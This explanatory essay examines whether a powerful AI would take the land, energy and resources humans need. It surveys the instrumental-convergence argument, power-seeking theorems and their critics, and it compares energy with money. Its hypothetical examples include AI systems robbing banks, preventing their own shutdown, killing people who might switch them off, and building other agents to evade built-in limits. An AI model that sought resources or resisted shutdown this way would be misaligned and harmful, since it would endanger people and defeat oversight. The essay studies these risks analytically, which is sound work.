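# Whether powerful AI would take the resources humans need to survive

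## The argument in outline and the terms it needs

Some researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) argue that a sufficiently powerful AI system could end human life by using the things humans depend on, such as sunlight, farmland, fuel and a bearable climate, for its own purposes. People would die as a side effect of a large project, much as the animals in a valley drown when engineers dam the river, even if the system neither hated them nor aimed to kill them. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, stated the claim early and compactly under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice". They wrote that human survival requires scarce resources for which AIs may have other uses. For example, very advanced AIs could harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy, and humans would be unlikely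 to survive if some other use of it served the AIs' goals better than supporting human life.

The best-known wording is shorter. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made out ...". The draft is dated 31 August 2006, and Oxford University Press published the chapter in 2008. The sentence comes from a passage about an AI that has mastered molecular nanotechnology, a hypothetical way to build things atom by atom, and could therefore rearrange the solar system without anyone being able to stop it. Readers who see the sentence alone, often in a slightly different wording such as the one in LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, do not see how much power Yudkowsky was assuming. The journalist Tom Chivers took the title of his book *The AI Does Not Hate You* from this sentence,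 which the computer scientist Aaronson calls Yudkowsky's aphorism in *Book Review*.

The idea predates the sentence. In March 1999 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote on a mailing list that if such a machine were even slightly better off with our atoms than without them, everyone could be dead, unless people had been wise enough to ensure that its power was ethical. Brown (1999), in *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, quoted the remark and disagreed. He answered that a mind running a trillion times faster than a human one would find moving bulk matter agonizingly slow, and would rather leave for whatever part of the universe best suited its projects, perhaps the surface of a neutron star. The objection that a powerful AI would prefer to go elsewhere is therefore about as old as the argument. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described a similar threat from a program that takes over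 the Earth's resources to build computers for proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers.

The point about atoms is weak if read literally. The bodies of all living people weigh roughly 400 million tonnes, less than one ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass, and an AI that needed carbon or iron would have richer sources. The sunlight, land and cool air that keep those bodies alive would be much more valuable to it. An AI might also harm people to protect itself, for example by killing them so that they could not switch it off. Bostrom (2012) mentions both reasons in *The Superintelligent Will*, where he writes that human beings "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources". Self-protection is a separate argument, and it could hold even if humans owned nothing worth taking.

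### Five premises and the objections to them

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. A powerful AI pursues goals, in the sense that it chooses actions by how well they bring about some outcome. Critics reply that AI systems may simply carry out limited tasks on request and never push steadily towards any outcome in the world.
2. More resources help with almost any goal. The main objection is that some goals are satiable, which means that a limited amount of resources fulfils them completely or almost completely.
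3. The resources that humans need would serve those goals too. Against this, critics point out that a wheat field is not a power station, and that turning one into the other takes time, equipment and energy.
4. The AI is able to take them. The usual reply is that force is risky, so an AI that is unsure of winning may do better by cooperating.
5. Nothing in the AI's goals or situation makes sparing humans worth the cost. One objection is that space holds so much more energy and matter than the Earth that sparing humans would cost next to nothing. Another is that humans may be worth more to an AI as trading partners than as victims. A third is that an AI with even slight concern for humans would accept a small cost on their behalf.

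If all five hold, humans lose what they need to live.

Premises 1 and 2 concern whether an AI would want more resources, and premises 3 to 5 concern whether its getting them would harm anyone. The two questions are easy to confuse. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, whose work supplies most of the reasoning behind premise 2, lists the ways a system might get hold of what others have: "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". Trade normally leaves both sides better off. Omohundro also expects such systems to look for new sources, including solar and fusion energy. A person can accept everything he wrote about wanting resources and still doubt that humans would go short.

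Premise 5 rests on the economic concept of opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use that somebody gives up. For example, a couple who keep a spare bedroom for visitors give up the rent they could have charged for it. Yudkowsky argued to the economist Bryan Caplan that leaving you alive has an opportunity cost for an AI that wants only paperclips, because it could have made paperclips out of you. Caplan (2016) reproduced the argument with his replies. He granted at least that AIs are not "automatically nice".

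Premise 5 can be written as *w* + *b* < *c*, where *c* is the opportunity cost of sparing humans, *w* is the value that the AI's own goals put on their survival, and *b* is whatever else it gains by leaving them alive, such as goods in trade or a war avoided. All three are measured by how much they count towards the AI's goals. If the AI cares nothing about humans and gains nothing else from their survival, *w* and *b* are both zero, and the premise holds for any *c* above zero. Abundance makes *c* small, slight concern for humans makes *w* positive, and trade or the fear of a fight raises *b*. Even small values of *w* and *b* can make the premise false if *c* is smaller still. Two people can therefore agree that *c* is very small and still disagree about whether an AI would spare humanity.

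### Terms

A final goal is something an agent wants for itself, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve another goal. A woman who sets her alarm to catch a train, and catches the train to see her sister, has one final goal and two instrumental ones. Premise 2 concerns only instrumental goals. An AI could place no value on owning power stations for its own sake and still try to acquire them. Omohundro calls such a tendency a "drive", which can mislead. Bostrom remarks that nobody would say people have a drive to fill out their tax returns, although filing them helps with most of the things people want, if only because it avoids trouble. A resource drive in this sense is a conclusion that a competent planner reaches, and it need not involve craving or greed.

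An indifferent AI is one whose goals give no weight to what happens to humans, while a hostile AI would want them harmed. A motorist who kills hundreds of moths on a summer night is indifferent to them in this sense. A hostile AI would hunt down the last survivors in a remote valley, but an indifferent one would leave them alone unless the valley held something worth collecting or the AI's industry ruined the climate there. The assumption that an AI would be indifferent needs its own defence. The Yudkowsky passage quoted on the LessWrong Wiki makes an exception for an AI that does love you, which will not want to break you up for spare atoms.

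Misalignment is the usual explanation of how an indifferent AI might come about. A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its makers intended. Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, compares the danger to stories about genies, in which people get what they asked for but not what they wanted. A milder version occurs in offices when a manager pays help desk staff for every ticket they close, and they close tickets without solving anyone's problem. A misaligned AI need not be indifferent, however. It might care about people in a distorted way, such as wanting them to be safe but not caring whether they are free.

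Brundage (2015), in a review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, defines a superintelligence as a system that vastly exceeds human intelligence in virtually all areas. Chess programs have long played better than any human champion, but only at chess. A superintelligence would have that kind of lead in engineering, persuasion, military planning and nearly everything else, which is why defences of premise 4 so often refer to it. "Intelligence" here has roughly Bostrom's meaning of skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. On that definition, an extremely intelligent system can have counting the grains of sand on a beach as its only goal. Brown, by contrast, expected in 1999 that a superintelligence would work out its own ethics, which would be more likely to be correct than ours.

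Free energy is a physics term for what Omohundro describes as "energy in a form which can do useful work". He counts it among the four basic resources that any physical or computational task requires, along with space, time and matter. A full tank of petrol holds free energy. After a long drive, the energy still exists as slight warmth in the engine, the road and the air, but no car can run on it. Food is free energy for people, and sunlight is free energy for crops. Sunlight can also power a solar panel, but light that falls on the panel doesn't reach the field beneath it. Economists call a thing fungible when any unit of it can replace any other for any purpose, as with money. Premise 3 depends on how close energy and matter come to being fungible.

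### From 2007 to 2026

Omohundro gave the argument its first systematic form. In a talk in San Francisco in September 2007, he derived four drives of self-improving AI from the economic theory of rational choice: efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity. His February 2008 conference paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, extended the claim to sufficiently advanced AI of any design and defined drives as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In *AGI-08 Talk*, his March 2008 presentation of that paper, he added that a system gathering resources has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts, and thanked Carl Shulman for comments. Shulman's published reply, *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010), argued that an AI also has less motive to fight humanity if it might win but could not be confident of winning. Bostrom's 2012 paper restated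 Omohundro's idea as the "instrumental convergence thesis" and added qualifications, including that rivals of similar power complicate the reasoning in ways nobody yet fully understands. In 2023 Nate Soares, a close collaborator of Yudkowsky's, argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI truly indifferent to humanity would destroy all sentient life that began on Earth. Soares conceded that this alone does not show that AI is likely to kill everyone, since one must also show that it is unlikely to care. A year later Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* answered people who expected the size of the solar system to protect humanity. In autumn 2025 Ryan Greenblatt took a middle position in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, arguing that if misaligned AIs took over, a large fraction of people would die, but literal extinction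 seemed unlikely. Levin objected in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026) that humans would fight back rather than let industry kill them as a side effect, so either relatively few would die or everyone would. By September 2026 the wider question had reached the general public. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had drawn over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within a decade, by any route, above 10%.

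## Why an AI with almost any goal could use more resources

Omohundro's case for premise 2 starts from a minimal definition of intelligence. In his March 2008 talk, he counted a system as intelligent if it tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. The definition covers any goal and any design, whether the system is built from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. He argued that all such systems face the same pressures.

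Omohundro's example was a chess-playing robot whose only goal, in the 2013 version, is to win as many games as possible against good players. More computing power would let it examine more moves, and money would buy it chess books and lessons from human tutors. It therefore has a reason to acquire both, and he points out that it could do so by breaking into other people's computers and robbing banks. It also has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it would then win no more games. Nothing in its goal counts against using burglary or murder to do these things.

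Designing a vaccine, digging a canal and playing chess all take space, time, matter and free energy. Omohundro holds that a system with more of these resources can achieve almost any goal more fully. It also benefits from getting them early, he argues, because it can use them for longer and keep rivals from getting them first. Since most resources lie beyond the Earth, he expects such systems to explore space and try to reach each region before anyone else. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, mention one exception, the goal of doing nothing, which extra resources hardly help. But they also describe an AI that only wants to prove theorems, and even that system could spend money on research assistants and computers. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, treats it as an observed fact that money, energy, computing power and skilled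 labour help with a very wide variety of objectives.

The argument so far leaves open whether an AI would get resources through honest work or robbery. Omohundro also describes ways for a system to get more out of what it already has. The chess robot could spend resources once on finding a faster search method, then save electricity in every later game. He expects a system to shift resources among its parts until an extra unit would be equally useful in each. By the same reasoning, a system would compare developing a better algorithm, buying resources and stealing them, and choose whichever gained the most for the resources spent. Harm to a victim would affect that choice only if the system's goals took it into account, or if police and courts penalized theft heavily enough. Omohundro recommends both giving systems such goals and enforcing laws against theft.

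The argument also requires an AI that pursues its goal hard. A robot that played a few games and otherwise left the world alone would not rob banks. Here Omohundro relies on a theorem from economics. A utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent maximizes expected utility if it picks the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. According to the theorem, an agent that does not act as if it were maximizing expected utility can lose resources for nothing. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep buying tickets from one city to the next and end up where they started. Omohundro argues that a self-improving AI would look for such weaknesses in itself and remove them.

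Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *AI prediction case study 5*, think Omohundro shows that an AI could develop these drives, but that the claim that it very likely would needs further assumptions. Humans are intelligent, yet many reject high-powered careers. People lose a little money to extended warranties and marketing tricks, but they rarely fall for the same trick until they are ruined, so the pressure to become a perfect maximizer may be weak. An AI might even judge the change dangerous, since it could permanently lose any values that its new utility function left out. Any series of choices also maximizes some utility function, however odd, so the theorem alone does not imply that an agent will gather resources. Armstrong and his colleagues still find the chess robot useful as a model of a simplified agent, much as economists find supply and demand curves useful.

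### Modest needs and cheap expansion

A superintelligence without rivals could still use far more resources than it needs to run its mind, because the value of resources depends on what an agent can do with them. With mature technology, it could turn matter and free energy into almost anything. It could think faster and for longer, create living beings or simulated civilizations, store backup copies of itself, or build defences. Such projects could easily use up more than one planet. People also accumulate far more than they need to live, but they do much of it for status, friends and influence, and a superintelligence without rivals would have nobody to impress. Bostrom calls it "entirely unwarranted" to infer from this that it would be content with enough computers to run its mind, and perhaps a pleasant virtual world.

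Bostrom adds that expansion would eventually take few resources. He imagines von Neumann probes, self-repairing spacecraft that build copies of themselves from the material they find. The AI would need only one successful launch, and the copies would gradually settle a large part of the observable universe. An agent has a reason to keep gathering resources as long as the next unit is worth more to it than what it uses up to get that unit. If it uses up less and less, even units worth very little are still worth collecting.

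The same reasoning applies to goals that concern only one place. An AI that cares only about its home planet could still use energy from distant stars to run computers that work out the best way to arrange that planet, and to build ever stronger defences around it. The thousandth layer of defence adds much less protection than the tenth, but it also takes fewer resources to build.

Bostrom gives the example of an AI that wants only to make 32 paperclips. It soon makes them, but it can never be certain that it has 32 and that each one meets the specification, so it keeps checking and acquires more resources to do so. Suppose it puts the chance of a mistake at one in a thousand, and each check cuts that chance to a tenth. The first check is then worth nine ten-thousandths of the whole goal, the next nine hundred-thousandths, and so on. The gain shrinks but never reaches zero, so an AI that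 can check without losing anything never stops. If it loses even a billionth of the goal's value with each check, it stops after six. Bostrom himself says the AI could go on without limit if doing so had no relevant downside and no other action had higher expected utility. Limiting the number of paperclips therefore doesn't limit the resources the AI uses. A small penalty for using resources could, but the designers would have to write it into the goal, since an AI that cares only about paperclips has no other reason to save electricity.

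Bostrom also makes exceptions. An agent may use more resources expanding than it gains if it lacks efficient spaceflight or the means to turn raw matter into useful equipment. The same may be true of an agent with rivals of similar power, since they could already have taken everything within reach. Both exceptions fit the period when humans would first have to deal with powerful AI systems, before any of those systems had such technology or had beaten its competitors. His case for unlimited acquisition is strongest for what he calls a singleton, an agent that faces no serious rival or opposition.

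### Goals that might stop short

Bostrom defines convergent instrumental goals as things that would help with a wide range of final goals, and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow rejects this inference. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he says that a billion dollars would help him with many of his aims, but he isn't going to try to become a billionaire because he values his time more and would probably fail. Some people answer that a superintelligence would face much smaller drawbacks. Gallow replies that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks are small has already assumed something about what the AI wants.

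Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits the inference into more steps. Power may help with most goals even if most agents don't pursue it, and most agents may pursue some power without pursuing so much that humanity permanently loses control of its future. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, for example, but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states, which can seek power without wiping out every competitor if they give some weight to the people who live elsewhere. The agents in these examples all care about others at least a little, which an indifferent AI by definition does not. The examples are therefore better evidence that an indifferent AI may be unlikely than that an indifferent AI would show restraint.

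Some goals give even an indifferent AI a reason to stop acquiring resources. Gallow imagines one whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stockpiling resources would delay the delivery. Once the milk has arrived, more resources can't make it arrive any earlier, whereas the AI with 32 paperclips can always look for a mistake that it could still correct. A short deadline has much the same effect if the resources wouldn't help enough in that time to make up for the effort of acquiring them.

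Impatience can have this effect as well. Suppose an agent values a benefit a year from now at a fraction δ of the same benefit today. If launching a probe uses resources worth *K* and brings in resources worth *G* after *d* years, the launch is worthwhile only if δᵈ × *G* > *K*. Bostrom points out that delaying the launch shrinks both sides by the same factor, so an agent that finds expansion worthwhile now will find it just as worthwhile in a hundred million years. But a very impatient agent may never find it worthwhile. If it halves a benefit's value for each year of waiting, a probe that takes twenty years to bring anything in must return more than a million times the resources used to launch it. That agent would still have a reason to seize a power station that is already running.

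Designers could also give an AI an aversion to side effects by adding a penalty to its goal for changing the world more than its task requires. They would have to choose a baseline for measuring change. If the penalty covers every difference from the world as it is today, the AI has a reason to stop other people from changing things. If it covers every difference from what would have happened without the AI, an AI that has cured a patient has a reason to let the patient die of something else. Omohundro doubted in 2008 that built-in aversions would keep constraining a system. He considered one with a revulsion against altering its own code, and expected it to get round the problem, perhaps by building other agents to do what it could not. That would work if the aversion covered only the system's own actions, but not if it covered the result, whoever caused it.

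An AI might also settle for a plan that is good enough. Economists call such an agent a satisficer: it takes the first plan it finds that passes some threshold, such as a 99% chance of success, and has no reason to use more resources to improve those odds. Yudkowsky replies that a satisficer may still build an AI that isn't one. If a task is long or tedious, handing it to a new AI that will pursue it relentlessly could easily pass the 99% threshold, and the threshold doesn't rule that plan out. This makes the plan possible rather than likely, since a satisficer may well find an easier plan first. Yudkowsky also argues that developers want systems that keep working when a problem is hard, and retrain or discard those that give up, so training may remove an AI's tendency to settle for good enough. Developers do have a commercial incentive to do this, but they can reward persistence at a task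 without rewarding the acquisition of resources beyond what the task needs. Only evidence from trained systems can show how well training separates the two.

A system with many goals is harder to satisfy than any of these cases suggests. If ninety-nine of its hundred goals can be fully met with limited resources, the system can still use everything left over to pursue the one that can't.

### What the theorems prove

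Anyone can think of goals that favour one side or the other, so several researchers have tried to prove what holds for most goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, describe the world as a Markov decision process. This is a finite set of states, with actions that move an agent from one state to another and a reward for being in each. The agent adds up its rewards over time, counting later ones for less according to a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as

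Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*(*s*) is the largest total reward an agent can get starting from *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent already has it. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. A state has high power if an agent that starts there can do well under many different reward functions.

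One way to count goals without favouring any of them is to shuffle a reward function's rewards among the states and count each arrangement as a goal. Suppose an agent cares only about where it ends up, and it can either switch itself off for good or enter a room and settle in one of two places. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three end states in six ways. Switching off gets the highest reward in two of them, so entering the room is best in the other four. If the room had 99 places, switching off would be best in one out of a hundred shuffles.

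Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. If one state offers copies of all the options that another offers, it has at least as much power under at least half of the shuffles. Under further conditions on how the paths separate, the action that keeps more options open also tends to be optimal under at least half of the shuffles. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) raises this share to at least three quarters for one toy environment. Optimal policies are a strong assumption, since no real system always finds the best action. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), defends them as a reasonable stand-in for highly intelligent agents, then extends the theory to learned behaviour.

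These theorems concern keeping options open, and shutdown is their clearest application. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad emphasizes this gap, noting that power in their sense is the ability to achieve one's goals, which an agent could want in order to save the whales.

Thorstad also objects to counting states. He replaces the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there, and that designers could make an AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. A defender could answer that a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but then the number of states was never a good guide to what agents will do. Thorstad also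 doubts that we can learn much about a trained agent from the shuffles. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives the values of a robber, but it does not follow that he could easily have become one. This is a good objection to treating an AI's goals as a random draw. It is weaker against people who have separate reasons to think that training produces strange goals.

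Gallow accepts the random draw of desires for the sake of argument and still finds less convergence than Bostrom does. He proves that for any two actions with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each one. He also finds that an agent with random desires is biased towards actions that leave less to luck, protect its present desires, or give it more choices later, where bias means choosing an action with a probability above 1/*n* when there are *n* options. He finds no such bias towards survival or acquiring resources as such. One objection is that most random desires would give an agent a use for control over the future, so it would collect resources early and spend them later. Gallow answered that he was "not at all confident" what randomly sampled desires would favour there. Bales and colleagues think both sides should pay more attention to the goals that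 future systems are likely to have, which human intentions and training will constrain.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, offers the most general positive results. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had already modelled resources explicitly, but only for a world divided into separate regions. Tarsney's model covers any finite tree of choices and chance events with at least three final outcomes. The agent maximizes expected utility over those outcomes. Its utility function is drawn at random from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no utility function, and gives zero probability to valuing every outcome equally. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the lotteries (sets of probabilities for the outcomes) it can bring about. He compares two positions, A and B, in four ways.

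| What position A offers | How an agent with random goals chooses |
|---|---|
| Every lottery B offers, and others besides | More likely A than B |
| Every lottery B offers, with room to shift each one slightly in any direction | A, with probability 1 |
| Every lottery B offers, and others besides, but only after relabelling the outcomes | At least as likely A as B |
| Every lottery B offers, with room to shift each one slightly in any direction, but only after relabelling the outcomes | More likely A than B |

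The result with probability 1 comes closest to the resource drive, because extra money, energy or computing power might improve an agent's chances whatever its goal. An agent would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach such a position. Tarsney admits that the link to resources requires "quite a bit of idealization". Real choices nearly always rule out some options, even if these are only other ways to use the same time.

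Thorstad does not discuss this analysis in his 2026 paper, and his objections affect only part of it. Dreamland is a problem for results that depend on relabelling outcomes, as the last two rows of the table do. The result with probability 1 needs no relabelling, and it holds for every expected-utility maximizer that prefers some outcomes to others, whether its goals came from a random draw or careful training. It doesn't hold for an agent that dislikes the act of seeking power. Tarsney allows for such agents, but thinks that if we know nothing about an AI's preferences, we have no more reason to expect it to dislike power than to like it.

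He also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent can take one of two paths. On the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. On the second, it can raise any one outcome to a 25% chance, and the other nine share the rest equally. An agent that values one outcome at 0 and the other nine at 1 expects 1 on the first path and 11/12 on the second. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the other nine at 0 expects 1/9 on the first path and 1/4 on the second. Which path gives more power therefore depends on how many of the outcomes the agent values.

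The ambiguity matters less as an agent approaches absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because no expected-utility maximizer can do better than that. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to be most useful for predicting the behavior of AI systems with a good chance of near-absolute power, and of relatively little use for systems in a world like today's, where seeking power is risky and nobody can hope for complete control.

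Even absolute power in this sense need not come at anyone's expense. Tarsney describes friends ordering pizza who are so deferential that any of them could get whatever topping they asked for. Each has complete power over the order without taking it from the others. He thinks power becomes at least partly competitive when people want different things and will not give way, but he leaves open exactly when seeking power would mean disempowering others.

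## Fungible resources: how far energy is like money

Premise 3 holds that the things humans live on would also serve an AI's goals, even if the AI had no use for them in the form in which humans consume them, such as bread. If the premise is false, machines and humans might share a planet as easily as a cow and a honeybee share a meadow, where the cow eats grass and the bee collects nectar.

### Separate niches or a shared budget

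*Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium*, an online essay, predicts that superintelligent systems would withdraw into their own economy in orbit, on the ocean floor or on asteroids. They would produce goods that people could not understand ("hyperwaffles"), and humans would go back to farming, crafts and care work. The essay argues that more intelligent beings value different kinds of things. Bacteria need carbon, for example, while humans also want money and internet memes. Axios' *Computers to be smarter than man by 2050, says AI expert* (2017) quoted a similar forecast from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who expected AIs to leave our part of the biosphere and "march out to where the resources are".

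But people who want memes also want phones, and phones require copper, lithium and electricity. Readers who replied to the essay pointed out that such higher wants have always led to more farming and strip-mining, and they doubted that an AI would leave bulk energy and matter alone. The author conceded that the overlap would be greatest early on, while the AI's technology still resembled ours, and that separation could fail if the AI ran short of resources before it had developed alternatives. This is a large concession, because every AI would start on Earth with roughly human technology. Schmidhuber has also described a less peaceful future in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, where he expects users to give AIs many goals that partly conflict with human ones, and the availability of physical resources to decide which goals win.

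*What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do* makes a hopeful comparison with ecology. Humans could wipe out jellyfish but find it easier to swim elsewhere, and they pay almost no attention to plankton. The essay argues that such avoidance and indifference are far more common in nature than destruction, and predicts the same between humans and AI. It acknowledges that people were just as indifferent to the plants and animals of the rainforests they damaged. The rainforests fared worse largely because people could convert them to other uses. A farmer can turn forest into pasture with a chainsaw and matches, but nobody has found a profitable way to put the sunlight on the open ocean to another use. The many species that humans leave alone are therefore weak evidence that an AI able to convert far more than humans can would leave us alone.

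Ecologists have a standard model of competition for resources, which *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* (2024) attribute to MacArthur. The number *N*ᵢ of individuals of species *i* changes at the rate

d*N*ᵢ/d*t* = *e*ᵢ*N*ᵢ(Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*c*ᵢⱼ*R*ⱼ − *m*ᵢ)

Here *R*ⱼ is the amount of resource *j* within reach, *w*ⱼ is its energy per unit, and *c*ᵢⱼ is how readily an individual of species *i* takes it up. *m*ᵢ is the energy an individual needs to keep the population steady, and *e*ᵢ is the efficiency with which any surplus becomes growth. The sum adds energy from every source, so a joule from seeds counts as much as a joule from grass.

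In the lectures' example, three species compete for two resources, and at most two of the species can last. Suppose there is only one resource. The first species can maintain its numbers only while at least 5 units remain, and the second only while at least 3 remain. The second keeps multiplying until only 3 units are left, and the first dies out without being attacked. Technology that converts resources into one another has the same effect as reducing their number. If owners can turn farmland, gas and rivers into electricity, populations that used to live on different things come to depend on one supply.

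The model assumes consumers that multiply as long as they have energy to spare, which an AI with a satiable goal might not do. The rule also seems to have exceptions in nature. Many species of plankton live on a few resources, and a contributor to *Have you read Drexler's CAIS proposal?* asks whether humans might survive in the same way among many AI systems. One common explanation for the plankton is that conditions in the water change before any one species can displace the others. Such changes would do little to protect humans, who cannot survive a bad season as a few cells and then multiply within days.

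Money is the most familiar resource that people can use to get many different things. If a wine collector and a book collector share a bank account, each case of wine leaves less money for books, even though neither wants what the other collects. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* applies the idea to a maker of diamonds and a maker of paperclips. Their products have little in common, but the best way to transport energy to their factories is probably similar for both.

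Energy is also like money in that an owner can save it, in a fuel tank, a reservoir or a stock of uranium. Omohundro (2007) expects self-improving systems to hide their resources by "energy encryption", much as people lock up their savings. Using energy for one purpose also means giving up another use, because the same joule cannot run two machines. Omohundro's balancing rule values a robot's camera and its memory chips on the same scale, by how much one more unit of each would advance the robot's goal, although no machine can turn one into the other.

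### What a day's food could do instead

Only free energy is like money in this way. For a system with a fixed volume, at the same temperature as its surroundings, physicists define it as *F* = *U* − *TS*. *U* is the system's total energy, *T* is the temperature measured from absolute zero, and *S* is the entropy, a measure of how widely the energy is spread among the system's particles. The fall in *F* during a process is the most work the process can do.

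According to the second law of thermodynamics, energy tends to spread out, and concentrating it again always spreads out at least as much energy somewhere else. Hot coffee warms the kitchen around it, and that heat never flows back into the coffee on its own. A heat engine therefore needs something hot and something colder, and it can turn at most 1 − *T*(cold)/*T*(hot) of the heat into work, with temperatures in kelvin. When the surroundings are at 20°C, that limit is 66% for heat at 600°C but only 6% for heat at 40°C, the temperature of a hot bath. Electricity is much more valuable, since a good motor can turn nearly all of it into work.

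An adult who eats about 2,100 kilocalories a day takes in 2.4 kilowatt-hours of energy, as much as a 100-watt bulb uses in that time. That much electricity could do any of the following:

| Use | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Smelting aluminium | 14 kilowatt-hours per kilogram | About 170 grams, enough for a dozen drinks cans |
| Running an AI chip | 700 watts, the maximum for Nvidia's H100 | Almost three and a half hours |
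| Driving an electric car | 0.16 kilowatt-hours per kilometre | 15 kilometres |
| Selling it to the grid | A wholesale price of 4 cents per kilowatt-hour | About 10 cents |

An AI that took a person's food would gain less energy than this. A power station that burned the food would turn perhaps a third of its energy into electricity, enough to smelt less than 60 grams of aluminium. The land that grew the food could supply much more. At a yield of 3.5 tonnes per hectare, a person who lived on wheat alone would need about 630 square metres. The grain stores only about a thousandth of the year's sunlight on the field. A solar farm on the same plot, producing an average of 10 watts per square metre of land, would supply about 150 kilowatt-hours a day, more than sixty times the energy in the wheat. That could run nine of those chips day and night, not counting the electricity for cooling.

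Producing a meal therefore mainly takes land, water and fuel away from other uses. People can use natural gas, for example, to make fertilizer or to generate electricity. Data centres already take some of these resources from farming. *The Many-Body Problem of the Data Centre* (2026) describes the cornfields of Virginia turning into "datafields". It argues that data centres compete with plants for space, water and sunlight, and with animals and humans for water and energy. It adds that data centres must offer humanity something in return, since people work hard to build more of them. An indifferent AI that controlled the land would not need to offer anything.

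### Where energy differs from money

Spent money and used energy are both lost to the spender, but other people can still use the money. A merchant who sells a case of wine to a collector can spend the same banknotes on books, whereas the energy a computer uses ends up as warm air and can't run a second computer. If an AI bought fuel at the market price and burned it, its money would stay in circulation, but the fuel would be gone. In this respect, comparing energy with money understates what other people could lose.

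Converting energy from one form to another also loses a larger share of it than exchanging currency loses of money. A modern gas-fired power station loses around 40% of the energy in its fuel. Turning electricity into food is much less efficient. Suppose that lamps and indoor crops together turn 2% of the electricity they use into edible energy. A day's food for one person then takes 120 kilowatt-hours, out of the 150 that the solar farm on the wheat field would produce each day. An AI that took the field and fed its former owner this way would gain only about 30 kilowatt-hours a day. If it had any reason to feed people, it would do better to leave some farmland alone.

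The value of a kilowatt-hour also varies by place and by hour. Companies ship alumina (refined aluminium ore) to Iceland because hydroelectricity is cheap there and hard to export. On sunny spring afternoons, the wholesale price of electricity in California sometimes falls below zero, although people would pay for the same energy that evening. Using more energy doesn't always save time. Steunebrink et al. (2013) give the example of a robot swimming through a mixture of cornstarch and water, which stiffens when the robot pushes harder. They add that some deadlines are impossible to meet, however much energy is used.

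Money also differs from energy in that it has value only while other people accept it. A litre of diesel will run a generator even if nobody thinks it is worth anything. An AI whose wealth consisted of dollars would therefore have a reason to preserve the banks, courts and businesses that make dollars useful, while one that owned power stations and robots would have much less.

Advanced AI could also make money easier to turn into results. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI makes capital an increasingly general substitute for labour. Today, someone who wants a bridge designed has to hire engineers, who can refuse. With capable enough AI, the same person could pay for computing time instead. Getting things done would then depend more on owning machines and electricity and less on the consent of workers.

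### Conversion needs equipment and time

Bostrom claims that basic resources could serve almost any goal, given mature technology. He describes better technology as a more efficient way of turning given inputs into valued outputs, and notes that developing it, learning to use it and fitting it into existing systems all take resources. An AI would therefore have to develop the technology that makes resources convertible, and even a superintelligence without rivals might decline to develop some of it if the gain were too small.

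Today's data centres show how limited convertibility still is. A data centre needs both chips and electricity, and whichever is scarcer limits how much it can compute. Ignoring cooling, 1,000 chips that need 0.7 kilowatts each can use 700 kilowatts, so another 2,000 kilowatts would add no computation until more chips arrived. The owner could sell the spare electricity and order chips with the money, but if the manufacturers had already sold all they could make, the order would have to wait, and a new factory for advanced chips takes years to build. A company with chips but no grid connection has the opposite problem, and even a lot of money may not get it connected this year.

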